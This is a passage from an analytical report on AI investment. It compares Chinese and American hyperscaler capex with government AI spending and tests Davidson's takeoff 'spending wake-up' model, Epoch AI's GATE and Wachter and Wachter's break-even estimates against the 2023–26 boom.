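China could therefore have idle centres and a chip shortage at the same time. Tencent didn't have enough chips in large, well-connected clusters near its customers, and an empty centre in a distant province was a poor substitute. India also had more chips on offer than in use, but private cloud companies owned the idle machines there, while in China much of the loss fell on local governments and state-owned companies.

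### Is China spending too little?

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $54 billion in 2025, using Alibaba's fiscal year ending in March 2026. That was 13% of what the four American hyperscalers spent. The table shows estimates of their 2026 spending, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, with two figures for ByteDance.

| 2026 ($ billion) | ByteDance at 200 billion yuan | ByteDance at 400–500 billion yuan |
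|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 30 | 60–75 |
| Tencent, if the fourth quarter matches the third | 37 | 37 |
| Alibaba, at its July–September rate | 30 | 30 |
| Three companies | 97 | 127–142 |
| Share of the four American companies' guidance | 13% | 17–19% |

Whether the three Chinese companies' share of spending rises depends almost entirely on ByteDance. If it spends only 200 billion yuan, their share will be the same as in 2025. Even with the largest plan, the gap in dollars would grow from about $360 billion to nearly $600 billion.

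Ke Yan of DZT Research told The Straits Times that the gap is "narrower than headline figures suggest" after adjusting for local costs, since data centres are much cheaper to build in China. Suppose chips make up half the cost of a data centre, as in ByteDance's January budget, and everything else costs half as much in China as in America. A dollar would then buy a third more capacity in China, and the 17–19% would become 23–26%.

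If Chinese-made chips provided half as much computing per dollar as American chips, cheaper construction would help less, and the same calculation would give only 14–16%. Chinese companies use a mix of both, so the real figure could be anywhere between the two results.

As at Microsoft, capex excludes much of the computing that Chinese companies rent. ByteDance leases data centres abroad, which gave it legal access to chips it couldn't import. It is also expanding through a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. Its capex may exclude part of these projects too.

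Tencent also prepaid 86 billion yuan ($12.8 billion) for computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than its capex for the quarter. That total is the difference between its free cash flow, which was negative 69.1 billion yuan, and the positive 16.9 billion it would have had without the prepayments, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Some of the prepayments may be for servers that Tencent will later count as capex, so adding the two figures could count the same machines twice.

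The evidence that Chinese companies underspend was strongest in 2025, when Tencent's capex was 10.5% of its revenue and the large cloud companies that Synergy tracks were spending nearly 18% of theirs. By the third quarter of 2026, capex was 19% of revenue at Alibaba and 39% at Tencent. Tencent, which had earlier doubled its share buybacks, by then owed more than it held in cash, so unwillingness to spend no longer explains why it has less computing power than its American competitors.

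## Why did state spending stay far below private spending?

The four American hyperscalers spent about 59 times as much in 2025 as the US government committed to AI, and they planned to spend more than 100 times as much in 2026. The United States is the best country for this comparison because its agencies publish figures for AI research and contracts.

| | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
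| Federal AI research | 4.2 | 2.8 (requested) |
| New federal AI contracts, yearly average | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Federal total | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Four hyperscalers' capex | 416 | 730 (middle of October guidance) |
| Private dollars per public dollar | 59 | 128 |

The research figures come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) and cover fiscal years ending in September. They include AI programmes and the AI-related part of other computing research. Congress can provide more than the president requests, and if it kept research funding at the 2025 level, the 2026 ratio would be 103.

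Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts for mentions of AI. They found that agencies had committed $7.2 billion under contracts dating from September 2023 to March 2026, or about $2.9 billion a year. That was roughly seven times the rate in the previous 20 months, which was only about $0.4 billion a year. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it at the Defense Department, but agencies had committed only 8% of the $91.8 billion.

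Both ratios are rough because some research contracts may appear in both federal rows and not all hyperscaler capex is for AI. The 2025 ratio would be 44 if three-quarters of the capex was for AI and the federal rows don't overlap, and 99 if all the capex counts and the rows overlap completely. For 2026 the range is about 77 to 260, allowing for uncertainty about what Congress provided. The federal figures are commitments, and actual payments were probably lower.

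Including other governments' spending narrows the gap only a little. South Korea planned to invest about $6.7 billion through its state fund in 2026. Japan's promised grants average about $5.7 billion a year if spread over seven years, at 150 yen to the dollar. Both sums cover chips as well as AI. Canada, Britain and India together plan to spend roughly $1 billion a year. With the American figure, the total is about $19 billion, or 2.6% of the hyperscalers' spending guidance.

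China's state spending is the largest unknown. SCSP (2024), an American think tank that favours more federal research funding, says China's government is raising research budgets, subsidising computing power and giving companies training data, but this doesn't establish a total. Even if the Chinese state spent $50 billion on AI in 2026, all these governments together would have spent less than a tenth as much as the four companies.

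### Who owns the supercomputers

Companies' share of AI supercomputer computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, according to Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset covers only 10–20% of such systems. It probably covers public ones better because companies are more secretive, so the true private share may be even higher.

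Epoch AI estimates that public computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, while private computing power grew 2.7-fold. If both rates continued after March 2025, the public share would be about 8% by the end of 2026. The four hyperscalers and Oracle also increased their share of AI chips, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share held by everyone else, including governments, AI laboratories and Chinese companies, fell from 37% to 29%.

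Governments lost their lead mainly because companies began buying far larger machines. Summit, a US government supercomputer that was among the largest in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025, xAI had built Colossus with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion, 35 times as much. El Capitan, the largest known public-sector machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

The public share of computing power is much larger than the public share of spending, partly because general scientific supercomputers count as AI supercomputers, but most spending on them does not count as AI research. US agencies budgeted $1.9 billion for high-end computing infrastructure and applications in 2025 and classed only $230 million of it as AI.

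### Testing the explanations

Governments may have spent little because private companies could already pay. This explains much of the difference in scale, since Microsoft or Alphabet could finance a data centre from its own cash flow. US policy also reflects this reasoning, as NITRD describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". But the 2026 request cut AI research by 33%, the same as the whole computing research programme. If officials had cut AI research because companies were doing it, they should have cut it more than other computing research.

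Governments also left their own needs unmet, which private wealth can't explain. Companies had no reason to provide supercomputers to all academics, yet the proposed National AI Research Resource got only a small pilot. US intelligence agencies lacked the advanced chips to fully test or use the newest models on their classified networks, according to a New York Times report cited in Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*.

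Slow budgets explain low state spending well in 2023 but poorly in 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release. Congress can also provide large sums when it agrees on a purpose. In July 2025 it gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion outside the regular budget. By the end of September 2026 the Pentagon had committed $148.5 billion of this, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon obligated $148.5B of $152.4B in OBBBA funding* (2026). That 15-month sum is about 21 times the federal AI total for 2025.

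China's government can direct money without waiting for a divided legislature. Local governments there built computing centres quickly, but many of the centres stood idle. Faster budget approval alone would therefore not have given AI developers much more useful capacity.

Officials may instead have seen AI as an industry to regulate or attract. The United Arab Emirates committed state-controlled capital to commercial projects, including the €30–50 billion it promised for French data centres and MGX's planned stake in Stargate. The Emirates had the money to run large public programmes, so this explanation fits their choice better than a shortage of funds does. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 likewise emphasised deregulation and private infrastructure.

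By April 2026 the White House wanted the government to own much more hardware. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* reports that the 2027 request included $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres, AI chips and supercomputers, which is probably part of the same request. The full $46 billion would be more than six times the federal AI total for 2025. The view of AI as a private industry therefore explains American government spending up to 2025 better than it explains the plans made in 2026.

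The administration asked for the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority. The request therefore depended on a separate bill that leading Republicans opposed. In June, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called another defence reconciliation bill "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". By late 2026, the obstacle was a dispute about how to fund the purchase, and perhaps a lack of support for the purchase itself.

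The absence of a military shock may explain that lack of support. Security officials were alarmed about AI, and in June 2026 President Trump told their agencies in a memo to move faster, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*. But the war under way was with Iran, and it led to a request for $80 billion in extra funding, while the White House's classified request for AI chips for the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies was $9 billion.

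Congress's priorities support the same explanation. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the regular defence budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, drones and munitions among the beneficiaries, but no AI data centres. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said that if reconciliation failed, he would consider giving up conventional weapons to protect drones. Drones had already proved effective in war, and it is harder to justify a data centre on those grounds. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody can observe how Congress would have reacted to an attack that clearly depended on AI.

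The best-documented reason for delay after a government decides to spend is a shortage of staff and sites. Cybersecitalia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA* reports, again relaying the New York Times, that the intelligence agencies had invested too little in buildings for advanced chips. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems need a lot of power and liquid cooling, and classified sites also need strict security. Even if Congress had approved the $9 billion at once, the agencies would have faced a long wait.

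But a government without a site can rent computing capacity. India did so for its researchers, and American agencies run many of their classified models on Amazon's cloud. A lack of sites therefore better explains why governments built slowly than why they budgeted so little.

### What the comparison leaves out

Direct budgets understate government support for AI, because much of it comes as tax relief, investments or cheap services. Tax relief may be one of the largest of these. American companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. If a company buys $100 billion of servers, this deduction cuts its first-year tax bill by $21 billion at the 21% corporate tax rate. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would cut that year's bill by $4.2 billion.

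The company pays the $16.8 billion difference over the next four years, so its lasting benefit is the interest it saves, about $1.9 billion at a 5% rate. If the hyperscalers put $400 billion of equipment into American data centres in 2026, they would postpone $67 billion of tax and gain about $8 billion. Every industry can claim the relief, but its lasting value for AI could exceed the government's whole direct AI budget.

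Cheap electricity and free land save a developer little compared with the cost of building a data centre. A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour saves $88 million a year. Building such a site costs about $26 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate. A thousand free acres, at $50,000 an acre, would save the developer $50 million.

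The table adds these items to the direct budgets. Its government totals are deliberately high, because they count planned spending as money already paid and include investments that the state hopes to recover.

| Public support in 2026 | Estimate ($ billion) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| US research and contracts | 6 | Research at the requested level |
| Other governments' programmes | 13 | South Korea and Japan pay what they planned, for chips and AI |
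| US tax write-offs | 8 | Interest saved on $400 billion of equipment |
| Emirati investment in France | 7–12 | The promise covers five years |
| Cheap power | 2 | One cent off for 20 gigawatts |
| US classified chips | 1–9 | From the money already moved to the full request |
| Total | 37–50 | |

Total public support is 5–7% of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending guidance, so the companies would still spend about 15 to 20 times as much. Counting all the postponed tax, instead of the interest saved on it, would raise public support to 13–15%. This estimate excludes Chinese state support and other sovereign wealth funds, which could add several percentage points.

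Loan guarantees would add little to state spending. If the remaining ¥4 trillion in Japan's plan consisted entirely of guarantees, and the state expected to lose 5% of it, the cost would be about $1.3 billion over the life of the plan. Direct equity stakes could add more, but the Pentagon's 2027 request included only $1 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in supply chains and technology generally.

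The chip shortage at the CIA and NSA is evidence against a large hidden budget, though it does not rule one out. Agencies that had secretly spent tens of billions of dollars on AI hardware would probably not need an emergency transfer of $800 million to get computing power sooner.

### What governments did instead

A permit can allow far more private spending than it costs the state to issue. For example, Texas approved the larger gas plant at Stargate's Shackelford site. The extra power was enough for more than 1 gigawatt of data centres, which would cost over $26 billion to build and equip. The developers still had to raise that money, but they couldn't have used it without the power.

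The federal government has also put small sums into faster reviews. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported in October 2026 that $83 million would go to four projects at the State, Agriculture and Transportation departments, to speed up permitting and bring AI into their work. If faster reviews saved a company a year of waiting on $10 billion it had already spent, it would save $500 million at 5% interest. This example illustrates the potential value of faster reviews but is not a forecast for these projects, because only some of them concern permits and most permits don't concern data centres.

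Export controls also cost the government little, because companies bear most of the expense. The American rules led Tencent to stockpile Nvidia chips and later to buy more Chinese ones. The rules may have left more packaging and memory for chips that Nvidia could sell elsewhere. The controls' effect on total spending is unclear, since they could also raise Chinese companies' capex.

Governments can also let companies build capacity for public use. Amazon announced a $50 billion plan to expand its cloud services for the US government, about seven times total federal AI spending for 2025. Agencies would pay for the services as they used them, so the upfront spending would count as Amazon's capital expenditure.

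### Did the superintelligence force bring new money?

The White House's AI announcements in the autumn of 2026 brought no known new funding. In a voluntary accord on 29 September, companies promised to work with independent auditors and prevent their systems from hacking others. President Trump signed an order the same day telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

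On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. It is also supposed to suggest better ways to respond to AI incidents under existing authorities. Neither Cybernews nor Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* mentions a budget for the force.

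If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, which is also the legal deadline for the president's budget request for fiscal year 2028. Any new programme the force recommends would probably have to wait until that fiscal year begins in October 2027, unless Congress passes a special bill.

The $46 billion request is a better guide to whether public spending will rise, though it came months before the accord. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reports that in October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to keep pressing for the reconciliation bill whatever the result of the midterm elections. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reports that lawmakers had not advanced the bill by late November. Congress had not passed the regular 2027 defence budget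 either, and the government was running on temporary funding that expired on 11 December.

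## What do these reactions imply for a future spending wake-up?

Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff assumes a spending wake-up, in which he expects AI investment to grow to trillions of dollars a year. His *Takeoff speeds report* lists the governments of powerful countries, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries as the actors who have to wake up. Governments would be joining this wake-up if they began buying AI hardware as eagerly as the hyperscalers do.

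Davidson thinks the wake-up will very likely have happened by the time AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, measured by what people earn for doing them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adopt AI for these tasks within a year, even if they haven't yet. About 6% is a reasonable marker for the start of the wake-up, because *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* equates that share with roughly $3 trillion a year of extra output. Davidson thinks the wake-up will probably come well before AI earns such sums, when impressive demonstrations make its potential obvious.

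### How fast spending grows in Davidson's model

Davidson gives continuous growth rates, which are convenient because the product of two quantities grows at the sum of their rates. A continuous rate *g* multiplies spending by *e*<sup>*g*</sup> each year, so it is lower than the equivalent yearly rate. For example, a continuous rate of 22% means spending grows about 25% a year.

| After the wake-up | Continuous rate | Yearly growth |
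|---|---|---|
| World spending on computation, central estimate | 22% | 25% |
| Lowest rate that wouldn't surprise Davidson | 10% | 11% |
| Highest rate that wouldn't surprise him | 40% | 49% |
| Share of world computation used by the largest training run | 75% | 112% |
| Spending on the largest training run, at first | 97% | 164%, or 2.6-fold |

The 97% is the sum of 22% growth in the world's supply of chips and 75% growth in the share of their computation that goes to the largest training run. If it lasted three years, spending on the largest run would rise 18-fold, while the number of chips would only about double. Davidson thinks the share could reach about 10% of a year's computation, for example if a developer used 30% of the world's chips for four months. A tenfold increase in the share takes three years at 75%, or two at the 110% rate in his detailed discussion. Once the share stops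 rising, spending on training can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, so the 97% later falls to 22%.

Davidson had no direct evidence of how fast the world can expand chip production when money is no obstacle, so he looked at four comparisons.

| Comparison | Continuous growth rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip industry revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | Demand was much weaker than after a wake-up |
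| TSMC revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | One company can take staff and customers from rivals |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | Munitions are simpler, and countries could convert existing factories |
| Construction of chip factories | 14–35% | Assumes that the number of factories doubles in the two to five years it takes to build one |

He gave the first comparison the least weight and narrowed the ranges for the other three to 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%. The midpoints of those three ranges average about 22%. He called his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

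### Has the boom already proved him wrong?

Hyperscaler capex has grown 70% a year since 2023. That equals 53% as a continuously compounded rate, the measure Davidson uses, and is well above the 40% that would have surprised him. But he was counting chips rather than dollars, so the comparison needs several adjustments.

If component prices affect all four hyperscalers as much as they affect Microsoft, the volume of their purchases will grow by roughly 56% in 2026, or 44% on his scale.

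Chip numbers are harder to estimate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since the 2023 surge, a continuous rate of 92%. Part of that growth comes from better chips. Davidson estimates that the number of calculations a graphics chip performs per dollar grew at 28% between 2006 and 2022, and subtracting this leaves 64%. To bring the figure down to 40%, chips would have had to improve by about 68% a year, a continuous rate of 52%.

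AI chips also took the place of other chips. When Davidson wrote his report, the AI chip market was already growing at about 30%, but he gave that little weight because he thought manufacturers were probably making fewer chips of other kinds instead of expanding. Epoch AI estimates that AI used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so AI's use can grow much faster than total production. If AI's use doubled in a year and everyone else's stayed the same, total production would have to rise by only about 12%.

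| Measure | Yearly growth | On Davidson's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex, 2023–26 | 70% | 53% |
| Four hyperscalers' purchases in 2026, without price rises | 56% | 44% |
| AI chips sold since 2023, adjusted for performance | 89% | 64% |
| Advanced packaging capacity, 2025 | 87% | 62% |
| All advanced logic chips, if AI's use doubles from 12% and other use is flat | 12% | 11% |
| Davidson's upper bound | 49% | 40% |

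AI's own supply chain has therefore grown faster than Davidson thought likely, even after adjusting for prices. Total chip production, which is closer to what he was estimating, may have grown more slowly than his central figure. These growth rates can differ this way only while AI uses a small share of total production. If AI's use of advanced logic keeps doubling every year from its 2025 level and other use stays flat, total production has to grow 12% in 2026, 21% in 2027, 35% in 2028 and 52% in 2029. The required growth would then first exceed his upper bound of 49% in 2029, or earlier if phone and computer makers also want more chips.

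Davidson's estimate for the largest training run has held up better, though partly by luck, because developers bought more machines than he expected and concentrated them less. Training costs have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or 88% on his scale, close to his 97%. If 53 points of that came from higher overall spending, only 35 came from giving the largest run a bigger share, less than half his 75%. This split is rough because the training figure covers a longer period than the capex figure.

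It is also unclear whether he would count 2023–26 as a wake-up. Of the three groups on his list, only the technology companies have raised spending sharply. If this was a wake-up, his estimates for AI hardware were too low. If it wasn't, the real wake-up will start from a base many times higher than he assumed, with fewer chips left to divert from other uses.

Davidson also worried that his model might be too cautious because its spending on hardware research grows faster after the wake-up but doesn't jump suddenly. Spending did jump at individual companies, such as Tencent in 2024, but the hyperscalers' combined capex fell slightly in the first year and then climbed.

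A wake-up would also bring more money for research, which may be slower to produce results. Davidson expects inflation-adjusted spending to grow 17% a year on hardware research and 25% on AI software research. He based the hardware estimate partly on spending on American defence research, which grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and on space research, which grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966 but started small. He warns that new researchers can take years to become useful, and that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because they duplicate each other's work. DeepMind's accounts support his caution, since much of its extra staff spending went on higher costs per person.

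### What if investors simply followed expected returns?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model with no separate wake-up moment. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary investment, AI hardware and research, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows how AI will develop. More computing power lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power.

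The planner can't buy unlimited hardware at today's price because *GATE* includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. If *x* is the new computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, each unit costs this many times its normal price:

((1 + *ax*)<sup>*χ*</sup> − 1) / (*χax*)

Here *a* sets the size of the cost and *χ* how steeply it rises. *GATE* uses values of *χ* above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. For illustration, if *a* is 1 and *χ* is 3, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the normal price per unit, adding as much as already exists costs 2.3 times, and adding twice as much costs 4.3 times. The last of these adds double the new hardware of the second but has almost four times the total cost.

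Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, even with these costs, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is 60 times what the four hyperscalers spent. The figure is so high because people earn about $50 trillion a year from their work, and AI that could do all of it would capture much of that value, so it can be worth spending huge sums to reach that point sooner.

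Potlogea and Ho tested two reasons why real investors might spend less. The first, that AI developers can't capture all the benefits of their research, barely changed the 2025 figure. Adding uncertainty about how much work AI will ever automate reduced investment to about 15% of world output, still nearly 40 times what the hyperscalers spent. They suggest other causes, such as fear of future taxes and regulation, but can't identify the main one. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may see something the model leaves out.

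The $25 trillion is more useful as a ceiling on the spending overhang than as an estimate of it. It is about 45 times the chip industry's annual revenue of $550 billion in Davidson's report, so the orders couldn't have been placed even if everyone had agreed with the planner. The same simulation has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model also has a single decision-maker, who never has to persuade a board, a bank or a legislature. It can't reproduce companies reaching different conclusions from the same public evidence, which caused much of the lag after ChatGPT.

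*GATE* does get the order of events right. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that in the model's simulations, money moves from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres while AI still produces little. Microsoft similarly raised its capital spending in 2023, before AI was earning much.

### What the spending implies about expectations

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the spending of the four hyperscalers and Oracle as given and calculates how much more productive AI would have to become for that spending to break even. This is the reverse of the approach in *GATE*. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

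The calculation has three steps. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion, which the paper treats as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned about $620 billion of it. In the model, when AI becomes *m* times as productive, the amount of equipment worth owning also rises *m*-fold. The companies therefore have to buy the difference, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock every year. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, that comes to:

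620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75) = 2,452

The right-hand side is their total capex in billions of dollars, including forecasts. Solving for *m* gives 2.7, which means managers are investing as if the AI part of the economy had become 2.7 times as productive.

The weakest number is the $1,090 billion for 2027, which is the paper's own estimate because no company had given formal guidance for that year. Even if spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, *m* would still be about 2.4.

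Managers' beliefs may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter say the investment could be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, or a race in which each company builds for a market share they can't all win. They also calculated *m* for each company assuming it would be the only survivor, and got values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So even a company that expected to beat all its rivals would need AI to become at least twice as productive.

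In the model, one piece of good news produces a temporary surge in spending. Once companies have the larger stock of equipment, they only need to replace what wears out. For spending to stay high, something has to raise their expectations again. The paper allows for up to two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps in 2029–30 | Assumed probability | Yearly investment afterwards ($ billion) |
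|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 441 |
| One | 50% | 1,186 |
| Two | 25% | 3,192 |

With no further jump, investment ends up 42% below the 2026 forecast, even though AI is as productive as managers had believed. Wachter and Wachter gave each year a 50% chance of a jump to represent the greatest uncertainty, not as a forecast.

The model doesn't explain the timing of the boom. With the usual adjustment costs, investment should rise quickly after a single shock and then slow down. Instead, the five companies' capex grew 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and their forecasts implied 98% in 2026. Wachter and Wachter leave this question open. The record suggests that spending accelerated because companies kept raising their expectations, as their repeated increases in guidance show, and because suppliers kept removing limits on what the companies could buy, as TSMC did by expanding its packaging capacity.

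### Do the earlier cases teach anything general?

Most companies raised AI spending more in response to visible demand than to technical ability. They raised it after ChatGPT but not after GPT-3, and investors reacted to DeepSeek only when its app became popular. Microsoft and South Korea's government were exceptions. Microsoft had backed OpenAI years before ChatGPT's release, and South Korea's government reacted within days to AlphaGo's Go match, even though nobody could turn it into a product.

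This matters if the next breakthrough happens inside a laboratory. Davidson notes that a developer whose AI could speed up its own research might use it for that instead of selling it. Outsiders would then see little new demand. The developer and its closest partner could raise spending early, as Microsoft did, while most other investors waited for a product.

The speed of each kind of response is more regular. Share prices moved within a day of Nvidia's forecast, chip deliveries clearly exceeded their trend five to eight months after ChatGPT's release, and large data centres took about two years to build. But a rise in share prices doesn't by itself increase spending on chips, and the larger investments in laboratories took months to arrive.

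Rivals copied each other's products much faster than they copied each other's budgets. Google announced a chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, but only Microsoft raised its capex sharply in 2023. The other companies' later increases could be imitation or a response to the same growth in demand. Imitation was easier to see by 2025, when Meta tried to match its competitors' computing power. The first company to move probably sets off a spending race only once its rivals agree on what they are competing for.

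Governments usually announced spending early but took much longer to pay it out, as in India and Britain. Stargate's partners were also slow, so a wide gap between promised and actual spending seems to come with any project that still lacks sites and contracts. The Pentagon, the main exception, committed nearly all of its special funding from 2025 within 15 months, because Congress had agreed on the purpose and the department could place large orders with existing suppliers. A military scare about AI could lead the United States to commit money similarly fast, although secure data centres would still take years to build.

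### Would the next response be faster?

Companies would probably recognise the next breakthrough sooner. In 2023 Alphabet and Meta had to decide whether generative AI deserved a large budget. By 2026 all four hyperscalers were discussing AI capacity with investors every quarter, and Alphabet had already promised suppliers $924 billion. The hyperscalers also have construction teams with experience, sites at various stages of development, and long-term contracts that they can try to speed up. Such a company can increase an order in weeks, whereas in 2023 it first had to design a new kind of data centre.

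More of the factories are also in place. Packaging plants that barely existed in 2023 are now running. Most advanced logic capacity still makes chips for phones and computers, so AI companies could get more of it by outbidding the makers of those devices.

The case for a slower response rests on how much of the slack the current boom has used. Before ChatGPT, the hyperscalers had cash to spare and spent about $160 billion a year. Doubling that took another $160 billion. Doubling the 2026 level would take another $730 billion, at a time when three of the four have negative free cash flow and investors have begun to punish rising costs. According to Wachter and Wachter, the five companies' capex will reach 2.4% of US output in 2026, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. (Some of the capex is abroad, so the comparison is approximate.)

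Memory makers expect to be sold out through 2027, and several data centres are waiting for power. More spending can't fix either problem quickly. If a breakthrough in January 2027 persuaded a company to start building a new chip factory that month, the factory would start producing between August 2028 and March 2029, based on *GATE*'s construction times. Until then, extra spending could buy only chips that were already planned, chips taken from other customers, or the same chips at higher prices.

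These arguments mostly concern different stages, so both can be right. Companies should decide to spend sooner after a breakthrough than they did after ChatGPT, but they may then wait longer for new computing power. Reported capex could therefore be a misleading early sign, since it would rise with prices before it added much capacity.

The fastest response might come from giving one developer a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson imagines one buyer taking most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC and making the largest training run a hundred times bigger. Nothing like that has happened, partly because Nvidia divides its chips among competing customers. On a smaller scale, Google and Meta could plausibly move chips from cloud customers or advertising to training within months, much as Microsoft gave some of its own teams' computing power to OpenAI.

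### Three years from the 2026 level

The four hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. The table extends that figure to 2029 at five growth rates. Two of the rates are Davidson's and describe growth in the number of chips, so those rows assume that chip prices stay constant.

| Basis for the growth rate | Yearly growth | 2027 ($ trillion) | 2028 ($ trillion) | 2029 ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
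| Goldman Sachs baseline | 16% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Companies' operating cash flow | 23% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Davidson's central estimate | 25% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Davidson's upper bound | 49% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Capex trend since 2023 | 70% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The lowest rate, 16%, comes from Goldman Sachs, whose baseline has worldwide AI capex rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion a year. The rate is based on capex reaching that level in 2031, the latest year mentioned in the bank's assumptions. The bank worked backwards from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales, which were far too low in 2023. The cash-flow rate is an Epoch AI estimate reported in Tokenfeed's *The AI buildout may soon cost more than it earns*. It is roughly how fast the companies could increase spending while using the same share of their cash.

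The last row is hard to believe because of the financing it would require. The four hyperscalers and Oracle earned about $199 billion from their operations in their latest quarters, or roughly $800 billion a year. If that grows 23% a year, it will be about $1.5 trillion in 2029. To spend $3.6 trillion, they would have to raise at least $2.1 trillion from outside that year, about ten times what four of them raised from bonds in roughly the first ten months of 2026. At Davidson's upper bound they would need about $0.9 trillion, which is still enormous but closer to what they are already doing. At his central rate, they could pay for almost everything themselves. They would need less outside money if AI revenue grew faster, and more if advertising revenue fell.

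A reasonable range for 2029 is therefore $1.1–2.4 trillion, or 1.6 to 3.3 times the 2026 level. Forecasts for 2027 suggest the upper half of that range, since the $1 trillion Platformonomics predicts would be 37% more than in 2026. Spending could also fall below the range. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario with no further jump in productivity, it would be $441 billion a year in the early 2030s, and a loss of confidence could cause cuts sooner.

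These figures also show that the next response may be hard to recognise. Suppose a breakthrough in 2027 raises spending growth from 25% to 49% a year. In 2029 the companies would spend $1 trillion more than if growth had stayed at 25%, but $1.2 trillion less than if it had continued at the 70% rate seen since 2023. An analyst who used the 70% trend as the baseline would therefore conclude that there had been no wake-up.
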